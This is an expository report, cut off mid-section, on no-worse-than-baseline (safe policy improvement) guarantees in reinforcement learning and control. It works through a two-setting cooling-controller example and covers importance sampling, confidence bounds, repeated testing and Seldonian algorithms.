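# No-worse-than-baseline guarantees in reinforcement learning and control

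## What a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee claims

A no-worse-than-baseline guarantee is a mathematical result about replacing one decision rule with another. The baseline is a rule that already works, such as a hospital's dosing protocol or the program that runs a building's cooling, and a learning algorithm proposes the replacement. Under the guarantee, the new rule performs at least as well as the old one, up to a stated tolerance and except with a stated small probability. Work on such guarantees comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn which decisions to take from the rewards that follow them, and from control engineering, which deals with keeping physical systems such as aircraft and power plants within their operating limits. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the subject safe policy improvement, where "safe" means only "no worse than before"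 and does not cover harms that the rewards leave out.

### States, actions and returns

Nearly all of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a model of a system that moves from state to state while a person or a program picks actions. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a cooling controller, it might be the temperatures outdoors and in the machine room. An action is one of the options available in that state, such as a low or a high chiller setting. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions, which is what "Markov" refers to. Each step also yields a reward, a number that scores it. For example, the reward could be 1 if the room stayed below its temperature limit during the hour and 0 if it did not.

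A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a policy might be to choose the high setting nine times in ten when it is above 30 degrees outdoors. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Most authors discount it, which means multiplying each reward by a factor γ for every step before it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 1, 0, 1 add up to 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The performance of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its expected return, meaning the average over all the runs it could produce from its starting states. The guarantees are about performance, which can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from a finite number of returns.

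With a good simulator, an algorithm can easily estimate a candidate policy's performance by running it many times. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that no accurate simulator exists for patients, students or customers, and that an algorithm experimenting on them makes its worst decisions early on, when it has the least data. The alternative is to learn from logs of the old policy's normal operation.

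### The basic guarantee

Call the known policy, usually the one now running, the baseline policy π_b, and let π be the policy that the algorithm returns. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the requirement in its usual form:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The slack ζ (zeta) is the amount by which the new policy may fall short of the baseline without breaking the guarantee. The confidence parameter δ (delta) is the largest allowed probability that the guarantee is false.

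This probability is over the data that could have been logged. The environment is unknown but fixed, and so is the performance of any particular policy in it. If the log had covered a different hundred days, the algorithm would have seen other outcomes and might have returned a different policy. δ limits the probability of getting a log that leads the algorithm to return a policy worse than the guarantee allows.

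A no-worse-than-baseline guarantee limits the probability that a run of the algorithm returns a worse policy, but the share of new policies that are worse can exceed that limit, as Thomas explains in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Suppose a thousand operators each collect a log and run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. Up to 50 of them may end up with a worse policy. But the algorithm may also keep the old policy when the evidence is weak. If it does so for 800 operators, all 50 failures could be among the 200 who got a new policy, and a quarter of the replacements would be worse. Thomas also describes an extreme case, an algorithm that returns "No Solution Found" with probability 1 − δ and a bad policy otherwise. It meets the requirement, although every policy it returns is bad. An algorithm that never returns a policy meets it too. Thomas therefore looks for algorithms that satisfy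 the guarantee and also return good policies often.

The probability can also be taken over environments instead of data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a version that holds the logged data fixed and uses a posterior distribution over the environments that could have produced it. This version supports a statement about the particular policy in hand, but it requires assuming how likely each environment was beforehand. From here on, δ is taken over random data unless noted otherwise.

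### A cooling controller with two settings

A very small example brings out most of the difficulties. A controller meets ordinary days (80 percent) and very hot days (20 percent), and each morning it picks setting A or setting B. The day then succeeds or fails, with these probabilities of success:

| | Ordinary day | Very hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Setting B | 0.65 | 0.30 |

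One day has no effect on the next, so the return is just that day's reward (1 or 0) and performance is the overall success rate. The baseline picks A 90 percent of the time whatever the weather. Always choosing A would score 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62, always choosing B would score 0.58, and the baseline scores 0.616. The best policy uses B on ordinary days and A on hot ones, and scores 0.66. The worst does the reverse and scores 0.54.

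The operator knows none of these rates and has only a log of 100 days under the baseline. On average, such a log contains 72 ordinary days with A, 8 ordinary days with B, 18 hot days with A and 2 hot days with B. The obvious way to learn from the log is to build the maximum-likelihood model, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and choose the best policy in that model.

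With probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, both hot days with B succeeded. The model then has B succeeding on every hot day and A on about 70 percent of them, so the learned policy uses B in the heat. On ordinary days the choice is close to a coin toss, because the estimate for B comes from eight days and has a standard error of about 0.17, against a true gap of 0.05. The result scores 0.58 if the toss favours B and 0.54 if it favours A. Either is below the baseline. (The number of hot days with B varies from log to log, too. Allowing for that, the probability that the log contains at least one such day and that all of them succeeded is about 11 percent.)

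An operator who wanted a guarantee with δ = 0.05 and no slack therefore does not have one. Allowing slack can hide this problem. With a slack of ζ = 0.08, a policy only has to score at least 0.536, and even the worst possible policy scores 0.54, so the guarantee does not rule out any policy. Whether a slack is small depends on the difference in score between good and bad policies.

Each estimate is right on average, but picking the largest favors estimates that are too high by chance. This is more likely to happen with estimates from two days, which vary much more than estimates from seventy.

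More data would help here. After 1,000 days the log holds about 20 hot days with B, and the chance of mistaking B for the better choice falls well below one in a thousand. More data is a less reliable fix in larger problems, because some combination of state and action nearly always remains rare. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Policies learned from the maximum-likelihood model beat the baseline on average but were catastrophic fairly often, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline made certain moves so seldom that the log held only one or two examples of them. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a similar example for learned world models, which are neural networks trained to predict the environment. The old policy hardly ever enters one region, where the true rewards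 are negative. The model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to part of that region, so the policy that is best according to the model goes straight there.

### Why compare with the old policy

A guarantee relative to the best policy would be more ambitious, but that policy's return is unknown, and proofs of such guarantees need a model that is accurate everywhere. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) bounds how far the policy from the estimated model can fall short of the best one. The bound grows with the model's largest error over all state-action pairs. Laroche and colleagues report that this error is always 2, its maximum, in their experiments because some pairs are missing or nearly missing from the data. With their discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, the bound allows a shortfall of 1,520, although the return in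 their grid never exceeds 1.

It is also hard to set an absolute target. In the example, every policy meets a target success rate of 0.50 and none meets 0.67, but one has to know the weather and the building to see this. The old policy's record already reflects both, so it can serve as the target. Thomas argues that, for a disease that is sometimes fatal, a new treatment policy should be called "safe" only if it is, with high confidence, at least as good as the one doctors already follow. Petrik and colleagues note that a product or hospital manager will not usually allow an untested policy to go live without some assurance about how it compares with the present strategy.

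The baseline can also make safe exploration possible. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that an algorithm needs some further assumption to explore an unknown environment without ever breaking a constraint, because it cannot otherwise know that an action is unsafe before trying it. One such assumption is that a safe policy is already known. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that an algorithm that starts with a strictly safe policy can learn with no violations, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

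### Five shapes of the claim

The formula above covers only the policy the algorithm returns at the end. That suits a company that updates its controllers once a year from logs. If the algorithm learns on the running system, the losses come from the policies it tries along the way, which the formula does not cover.

One remedy is to require that no update make the policy worse. Delgrange and colleagues allow each new policy to change the probability of an action only by a factor between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. For finite problems, and with exact knowledge of how much better each action is than the current policy, they prove that no policy in the sequence is worse than its predecessor. The baseline therefore changes with every update. When the updates rely on data instead, the allowed losses and failure probabilities add up. Ten updates with a slack of 0.01 each can end 0.10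 below the starting point, and if twenty updates each fail with probability at most δ = 0.05, their failure probabilities can sum to 1.

Other guarantees keep the original baseline and constrain the total reward over time. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that can afford to lose at most 10 percent of its revenue at any point in time. After every round, the total reward so far must be at least 90 percent of what the default option would have earned. An algorithm can therefore play the default to build up a margin above this threshold, then use that margin to experiment.

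Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, argue that a good average over many episodes is not enough, because a robot could damage itself in one of them. They require the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold somewhat below the baseline's, and allow a probability of at most δ that any episode violates this.

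Control engineers go further and want to rule out any bad run. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified high-performance controller runs the system while a decision module checks its proposed actions. A verified baseline controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover. The high-performance controller can be learned, as in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Unlike the other guarantees, this one is about staying within limits, and it leaves open whether the new controller earns more reward than the baseline.

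| Scope of the claim | What must hold | Form in which one knows the baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final policy | With probability 1 − δ, performance is at least the baseline's minus ζ | A policy; a number; or only data recorded under it | Laroche and colleagues; Thomas; Simão and colleagues (below) |
| Every policy in a sequence | Each policy performs at least as well as the one before | A policy, namely the previous one | Delgrange and colleagues |
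| Cumulative reward at all times | With probability 1 − δ, after every round, total expected reward is at least a fraction 1 − α of the default's | A number (the default's mean reward), or estimated during the run | Wu and colleagues |
| Every episode | With probability 1 − δ, each episode's expected reward stays above a fixed threshold | A policy, or data recorded under it | Li and colleagues |
| Every run without exception | The system never leaves its permitted states | A policy, with a proof of where it can recover | *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* |

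The third column matters because someone who has the baseline as a policy can run it, or copy its choices in states with little data. A test of the kind Thomas proposes needs only a number to compare against. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the user can set that number freely, including above the baseline's score to require an actual improvement. But the number usually comes from data too. In the cooling example, estimating the baseline's success rate from a log of 100 days gives a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the best policy's 0.044 advantage over the baseline.

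Petrik and colleagues show that the order of the comparison also matters. If one compares the candidate's most pessimistic estimate with the baseline's most optimistic one, even the baseline can fail the test. Comparing the two policies within each possible environment avoids this, but requires a known baseline policy.

Sometimes the baseline policy is unknown and only records of its decisions exist. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions dialogue systems, drug tests and crop management, where people made the decisions and nobody wrote down the rule. The paper estimates the baseline from the frequencies of its actions, which weakens the guarantee. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ is a further error allowance that the user picks, and the slack grows by a term inversely proportional to the square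 root of the number of recorded runs. For two states, two actions, one-step rewards of at most 1, a hundred runs and δ′ = 0.01, the extra slack is 0.78, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 152,000 runs. In the paper's experiments, though, the estimated baseline performed nearly as well as the true one, so the theorem is probably far too pessimistic about the method.

### Averages and weak baselines

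Except for the Simplex claim, every guarantee in the table is about expected reward, so a controller can meet it and still sometimes do very badly. Suppose the old controller earns 100 every month, and the new one earns 103 in ninety-nine months out of a hundred and nothing in the remaining one. The new average is 101.97, so the new controller passes even if the guarantee allows no slack. Li and colleagues motivate their stricter condition with a robot that should come to no harm while learning to walk, but they bound only the expected reward of each episode, so a policy with a high enough expected reward may still fall over occasionally.

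Averaging over states has the same effect. In the cooling example, a policy that always uses B on ordinary days and chooses between A and B by coin toss on hot days scores 0.62 overall, against the baseline's 0.616. But its success rate on hot days is 0.50, compared with the baseline's 0.66. If failure is worse on hot days, the rewards have to reflect that, because the guarantee covers only performance as measured by those rewards.

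The guarantee also depends on the quality of the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues stress that these methods assume the baseline is safe and put no lower bound on the safety of the resulting policy. A poor baseline makes the guarantee easy to meet. No policy scores below the worst cooling policy's 0.54, so any replacement for that policy meets the guarantee. A baseline that chooses between A and B by coin toss each day scores 0.60, slightly less than the original baseline. It also makes learning easier, because its log contains about ten hot days with B instead of two. The chance of seven or more successes in those ten days is about 1 percent.

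Laroche and colleagues measured this effect on randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions. They varied the baseline's performance between that of a uniformly random policy and that of the optimal one, and recorded each method's mean performance and its performance in the worst 1 percent of runs. When the baseline was one tenth of the way from random to optimal, plain learning from the maximum-likelihood model was among the best methods by both measures. When it was nine tenths of the way, every method they tried fell below the baseline in the worst runs, except those that copy the baseline where data are scarce. The baseline's quality is therefore the first thing to check when a paper reports that its algorithm never did worse than the baseline.

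## Testing a candidate policy on recorded data

The most direct way to get the guarantee is to keep the old controller running while an algorithm proposes a replacement, then check the replacement against the log before switching it on. But the log shows only what happened under the old policy. The cooling controller chose setting A on nine days in ten, and nobody knows how setting B would have done on those days. Estimating one policy's performance from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a lower confidence bound to the estimate, and the same three researchers then built a complete learning algorithm around that bound.

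### Accept or reject

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* takes from the user a log of runs, the confidence parameter δ and a minimum performance ρ₋, such as the baseline's score minus the slack. It then works in four steps.

1. It puts one fifth of the runs in a training set and keeps the other four fifths as a test set.
2. It searches for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
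3. It uses the test set to compute a number L that lies at or below the candidate's true performance with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if L is at least ρ₋. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

The guarantee depends only on the safety test in steps 3 and 4. A candidate whose true performance is below the limit passes only if L is too high, which happens with probability at most δ. The search in step 2 can therefore use any learning method. If the search is poor, the user may miss an improvement, but the guarantee still holds.

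The search for a candidate policy uses the training runs to predict what L will be for each policy, given the size of the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted L. With few runs this search overfits, meaning it finds a policy that does very well on the training runs by luck and then fails the test. The remedy is to search only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, a half-and-half mixture can move that probability only to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking on the rest, picks the mixing proportion.

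### Why reweighting gives the right average

Step 3 needs an estimate of the candidate's performance from runs that the candidate never made. The method is importance sampling. Write τ for a run with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, and R(τ) for its return. Under the old policy π_b, the probability of the run is

$$\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b) = d(s_1)\prod_{t}\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

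where d gives the probability of the starting state and P the probability of each transition. Under the candidate π, only the policy's own factors change. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels everything about the environment and leaves the importance weight:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Anyone who knows the two policies can compute this without a model of the environment. Now multiply each recorded return by its weight and take the average over runs of the old policy:

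$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_b}[w(\tau)R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi)\,R(\tau) = \rho(\pi)$$

Each recorded run is weighted by how likely the candidate is to produce it relative to the old policy, so a run that the candidate would produce twice as often counts double. On average, the weighted returns therefore equal the candidate's expected return.

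The derivation assumes that the old policy has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. If it never takes one of those actions, the runs with that action are missing from the sum. Thomas and colleagues show that this makes the average too low, as long as returns are never negative. A lower bound on the average is therefore still a lower bound on the candidate's performance, so the test may reject a good policy, but its guarantee holds.

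In the cooling example, one candidate uses B on ordinary days and A on very hot days. An ordinary day on which the old controller chose B has weight 1/0.1 = 10, and a very hot day on which it chose A has weight 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. All other days have weight 0, because the candidate would not have made those choices. The average is 0.08 × 10 × 0.65 + 0.18 × 1.11 × 0.70 = 0.52 + 0.14 = 0.66, which is the candidate's true success rate.

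Weighting increases the variance. About three quarters of the log gets zero weight, and each success on an ordinary day with B counts as ten. The weighted result of a single day has a standard deviation of about 2.2, compared with 0.49 for the unweighted result.

### Three lower bounds

Such a noisy estimate needs a careful lower bound. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual choice, gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ by subtracting b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the average of n values, where b is the largest value possible. For importance-weighted returns, b can be very large. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 runs of a short version of mountain car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. The true expected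 return was known to lie between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million.

Their own inequality replaces every weighted return X above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. With Y = min(X, c), sample average Ȳ and sample variance V, the bound is

$$L = \bar{Y} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

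A low threshold c lowers the mean too much, and a high one makes the middle term of the bound too large. The method sets aside one twentieth of the data to choose c. For mountain car, the best value was around 100, and the bound was 0.154.

The other two options give tighter bounds but less certain guarantees. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large n, and subtracts about 1.645 standard errors from it when δ = 0.05. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and uses roughly the fifth percentile of their averages as the lower bound, after correcting for bias and skew. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls the algorithm "safe" with the truncated inequality and "semi-safe" with the t-test or the bootstrap, whose error rates are only approximately δ.

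*High Confidence Policy Improvement* tested how approximate the bounds are by computing 95 percent lower bounds on the mean of a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, 100,000 times for each of several sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. A 95 percent lower bound should be above the true mean at most 5 percent of the time. The truncated inequality never produced a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent with small samples and approached 5 percent as they grew. This is typical of distributions with long upper tails, because rare large values raise the average and the standard error together. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5 percent. In a rerun with a million trials, Thomas found that it was slightly above 5 percent.

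The gamma distribution in this experiment has a standard deviation only 0.7 times its mean, whereas the ratio is 3.4 in the cooling example and far larger for long runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the ordering of the three bounds than for the reliability of the approximate ones on real importance-weighted data.

### How long the cooling operator has to wait

The candidate's true advantage over the baseline is 0.66 − 0.616 = 0.044. The t-test's lower bound averages 0.66 − 1.645 × 2.2/√n, which reaches 0.616 at about 6,900 test days. The test set is four fifths of the log, so the operator needs about 8,600 days in all, or more than 23 years of daily decisions. Even then the test passes only about half the time, because the bound falls below its average in half of all logs. An 80 percent chance of passing takes about 15,700 test days.

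| Method | Test days until the average 95% lower bound reaches the baseline |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 77,000 |
| Truncated inequality | 22,500 |
| Student's t-test | 6,900 |
| t-test on the paired difference | 6,500 |
| t-test on the paired difference, with a constant subtracted from rewards | 2,300 |

Truncation does not help here because the largest value, 10, occurs on 5 percent of days, and cutting it lowers the mean too much. The bootstrap would need about as many days as the t-test.

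The top three rows treat the baseline's 0.616 as known exactly, but it is also estimated from data. In *Δ-OPE*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) point out that a company deciding whether to ship a recommendation policy cares about the difference from the policy in production, and that one log can supply both estimates. When the baseline recorded the log, each day contributes (w − 1) × r to the estimated difference, where r is the reward. The estimated difference has less variance than the candidate's estimate alone if the baseline estimate's variance is less than twice the covariance between the two estimates. In the cooling example the condition holds (0.24 against 0.51), but the reduction is small because nearly all of the noise comes from the candidate's estimate.

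Subtracting a constant from the rewards saves much more. Since w − 1 averages to zero, this leaves the expected difference unchanged. But it removes the noise that comes from how many ordinary days with B the log happens to contain. Without the constant, such a day adds 5.85 on average simply for being in the log. With the best constant, 0.644, it adds 3.2 after a success and −5.8 after a failure, or nearly nothing on average. (The operator would have to estimate the constant from the training set.)

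In simulations, Jeunen and Ustimenko found that paired estimates had lower error and narrower intervals. On a short-video platform, they ran live tests of policies trained on lower bounds of this kind. The policy trained on the paired bound raised the platform's reward measure by 0.14 to 0.32 percent over the production policy, and the one trained on the ordinary bound raised it by 0.04 to 0.27 percent. Those intervals overlap and the tests had different numbers of users, so the live tests are weak evidence that pairing itself helps.

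A doubly robust estimator predicts rewards with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. In the cooling example, it would still need about 2,300 recorded days even with a perfect model of all four success rates. The remaining noise comes from ordinary days with B, each of which ends in a success or a failure. The old controller produces only eight of these days in a hundred.

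Recording different data avoids this problem. If the controller chose A or B by coin toss during logging, no weight would exceed 2, and the plain t-test would need only about 1,240 days. The coin toss scores 0.60 instead of 0.616, so this would add about 20 failed days over the whole period. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set the recording policy's probabilities. It notes that the standard estimators have strong guarantees in the limit of large samples, but that with finite samples the recording policy dramatically affects bias and variance.

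### Long runs

The cooling example is easy because one day does not affect the next, so each day is a separate run. When choices have later consequences, a run covers many steps, and the steps' weights are multiplied together. If the operator had to treat a week as one run, the largest weight would rise from 10 to 10 million. The average squared weight, which drives the variance, would rise from 8.2 to 8.2⁷, or about 2.5 million. The number of runs needed for a given precision also grows roughly exponentially with the length of the run.

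Thomas gives an example on a small grid with four moves and up to 100 steps per run, where the data came from a policy that moved at random. The weighted returns of 500,000 runs averaged 0.900, which matched the new policy's true performance to three decimals. But over 350,000 of those returns were approximately zero and the largest was 68, so a user with only a few runs would often have underestimated the policy. The largest possible weight was close to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

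One improvement, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, because later actions cannot affect it. On the same 500,000 runs, its estimates ranged from 0.8 to 1.6. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, report using it in most of their applications at Adobe. However, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that for runs of finite length, neither this method nor a newer one that reweights by how often each policy visits a state is guaranteed to reduce the variance. They also give conditions under which the variance of these two methods grows only polynomially with the length of the run, while that of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially.

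Evaluating a policy with a learned model avoids the product of importance weights. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) fit a model of the environment to the log, simulate the new policy in it, and bootstrap the resulting estimate. This needs far less data than importance sampling, but if the environment is not in the class of models they fit, the estimate stays wrong however much data is collected. For such cases they bootstrap a doubly robust estimator instead. Neither method has a finite-sample guarantee.

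*Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) covers logs that lack the old policy's action probabilities. The method estimates them and aims for the smallest variance in the limit of many runs. It still assumes that the old policy gives some probability to every action the new one takes, and that the importance weights have finite variance. Because the analysis is for large samples, a safety test built on it would be approximate, like the t-test.

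### Gridworld, mountain car and advertising

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* tests its algorithm on three problems, with δ = 0.05 and the limit set to an estimate of the starting policy's score. The gridworld has 16 squares and runs of at most ten steps, and Thomas reports a starting score of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 recorded runs, only the variant that combined the bootstrap with cross-validated mixtures ever changed the policy, but every variant improved it with 700.

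On the mountain car task, the truncated inequality produced an improvement with data from 900 runs, or from 400 with cross-validated mixtures. The t-test needed fewer runs, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 runs, all three methods led directly to an optimal policy.

The advertising problem is harder, because users seldom click. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator, trained on real data from a large company's website, in which a policy chooses between two groups of advertisements for each user up to 20 times. The old policy got 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. With the truncated inequality, about 2 million recorded users gave a 95 percent lower bound of 0.077, enough to show an improvement, and 5 million users raised the bound to 0.0803. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so this was one to three weeks of traffic, but a hospital or a building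 could not collect that much data.

The observed error rates were zero in the gridworld and in advertising and under 0.6 percent in mountain car, far below the 5 percent allowed. The advertising result comes from only ten repetitions, and an algorithm with a true error rate of 5 percent would make no errors in ten repetitions about 60 percent of the time.

These error rates are for a version of the algorithm that improves the policy repeatedly. It runs the best policy accepted so far, adds the new runs to the log, and searches again. This helps because data from a better policy are more informative about policies that are better still. With 200 runs of mountain car, the repeated version reached between 0.70 and 0.86 on average with the t-test or the bootstrap, while a single round reached about 0.6.

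The proof does not fully cover these experiments. The paper proves its guarantee for an algorithm called Daedalus, which discards its test data whenever it accepts a policy, but the experiments used Daedalus2, which keeps the data. In Daedalus2, an early test result affects which policy runs next, and so what data the algorithm later learns from. The algorithm then tests the resulting candidate on the same early data again. The paper argues that this reuse has little effect, and the low error rates are consistent with that, but the exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

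### Many candidates and many updates

The algorithm tests only one candidate because each extra test is another chance to accept a bad policy. If the user tests two bad policies on the same data, each passes with probability up to δ, so at least one passes with probability up to 2δ. With twenty bad candidates, δ = 0.05 and independent errors, that probability can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Searching for a policy on the test data amounts to testing every policy that the search considers. When Thomas picked the policy with the best lower bound on the whole log and tested it on the same log, the error rates were significantly too large. Testing each of k candidates at δ/k would restore the guarantee, but for twenty candidates it roughly triples the data that a t-test needs.

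The same arithmetic applies to updates over time. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the probability of accepting at least one policy below the limit over k rounds was at most min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to min(1, kδ), using Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that any of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities. For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore 0.50 rather than 0.10. Thomas notes that it may not be tight. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 0.40 for ten rounds, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether this smaller bound holds. Rounds in which the test rejects the candidate also count towards k.

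Slack also adds up over updates, but only over those the test accepts. If each update may be up to 0.01 worse than the latest policy, twelve accepted updates could take the cooling controller from the best policy to the worst. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug can be approved even if it is slightly worse than the current one, and the next drug is then compared with that worse drug.

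*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies medical software whose maker keeps proposing new versions. One rule compares each version with the first one approved, which guards against bio-creep, a gradual decline below that first version, but allows later versions to lose any gains. Another compares each version with the current one, which protects gains but allows bio-creep. Neither rule controls the error rate over time, and bio-creep occurred regularly under such rules in simulations. Rules that limited the number or share of bad approvals controlled bio-creep and still approved good versions nearly as often.

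Daedalus keeps its limit fixed at the starting policy's score, so small allowed losses cannot add up over successive updates. However, a later policy may pass even if it is much worse than the current one. An operator who wants to prevent both problems has to test each new policy against both the starting policy and the current one.

### Tests that stay valid when repeated

One fix is to divide a fixed error budget δ among all future tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Statistical Gödel Machines* for systems that keep modifying themselves, running the kth test at error level δ/[k(k+1)]. These levels add up to at most δ however many tests follow, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. With δ = 0.05, the first test runs at 0.025, the second at 0.0083 and the tenth at 0.00045.

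Later improvements are therefore harder to prove. The authors calculate that, with at most 512 observations, their test has a 29 percent chance of detecting one particular improvement at a significance level of 0.05, and under 5 percent at the level used for the tenth test. In the second case, no test could have more than a 15 percent chance. The authors also prove that if the evidence available to each test is limited in a certain sense, the expected number of updates the system ever accepts is finite.

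In one experiment, a program proposed sequences of 40 changes to the settings of a numerical solver. When it accepted changes after a quick check, 76.5 percent of 2,000 sequences included at least one accepted change that brought no improvement. With a separate confirmation test, none did, but the test required nearly nine times as many evaluations. There were also no errors with plain tests at 5 percent each, so this experiment is better evidence for a separate confirmation test than for a shrinking error budget.

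An operator may check the data every day and stop as soon as the test passes. A t-test used this way passes bad policies with probability much higher than δ. A test based on betting allows repeated checking. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before each new paired comparison X, which lies between −1 and 1, it stakes a fraction λ of the wealth on the candidate, so the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λX. If the candidate is no better than the old policy, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the operator can check as often as desired and accept the candidate once the wealth reaches 20.

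*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applies this idea to importance-weighted data from one-step problems like the cooling example. The intervals are valid at any time and any sample size. In experiments they were not much wider than approximate intervals, but the paper has no theory of their width. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) also allows weights with no common upper limit and a recording policy that changes over time.

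When fresh data are hard to obtain, developers may have to reuse the test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) allows this by telling the developer only whether each modification passed. The developer's possible next steps then form a tree with two branches at each test, and the procedure can divide the error budget over that tree. It also uses the correlation between the test results of successive versions of a model, which tend to be similar. The budgets that Feng and colleagues use, however, require all the data to come from the same source, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out.

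### Seldonian algorithms

Nothing in the accept-or-reject procedure is specific to rewards. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in Science in 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and colleagues generalize it to what they call Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes down one or more functions g that measure undesirable behavior, with positive values meaning that the behavior is present. The algorithm must then satisfy

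$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad \text{for each } i$$

where a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns when given the data D. Setting g to the baseline's performance minus the slack and the new policy's performance gives back the guarantee of this report. Other choices of g cover other kinds of harm. The authors' examples include a predictor of students' grades that must not favor one gender, and a controller for insulin doses that must not cause low blood sugar more often than the existing treatment.

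The cooling operator, for example, could add a second function requiring that the success rate on very hot days be no lower than before. The algorithm returns a new policy only if it passes both tests. If the operator wants both requirements to hold with probability 0.95, the 0.05 allowed chance of error has to be split between the two tests, perhaps as 0.025 each. Each test then needs more data, and the algorithm is more likely to keep the old policy.

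## Copying the baseline where data are thin

The accept-or-reject test either replaces the old policy everywhere or keeps it everywhere, which wastes part of the log. The cooling operator has data from plenty of ordinary days but only two very hot days with setting B, so it would make sense to change the policy on ordinary days and keep the old one on very hot days. Petrik and colleagues studied how to mix an old and a new policy state by state in this way, and Laroche and colleagues then found a version that is fast to compute and still has a proven guarantee.

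### The gain that holds in every plausible model

Petrik and colleagues start from the maximum-likelihood model and put an error margin around each state-action pair. If the log contains N(s,a) examples of action a in state s, the margin is

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

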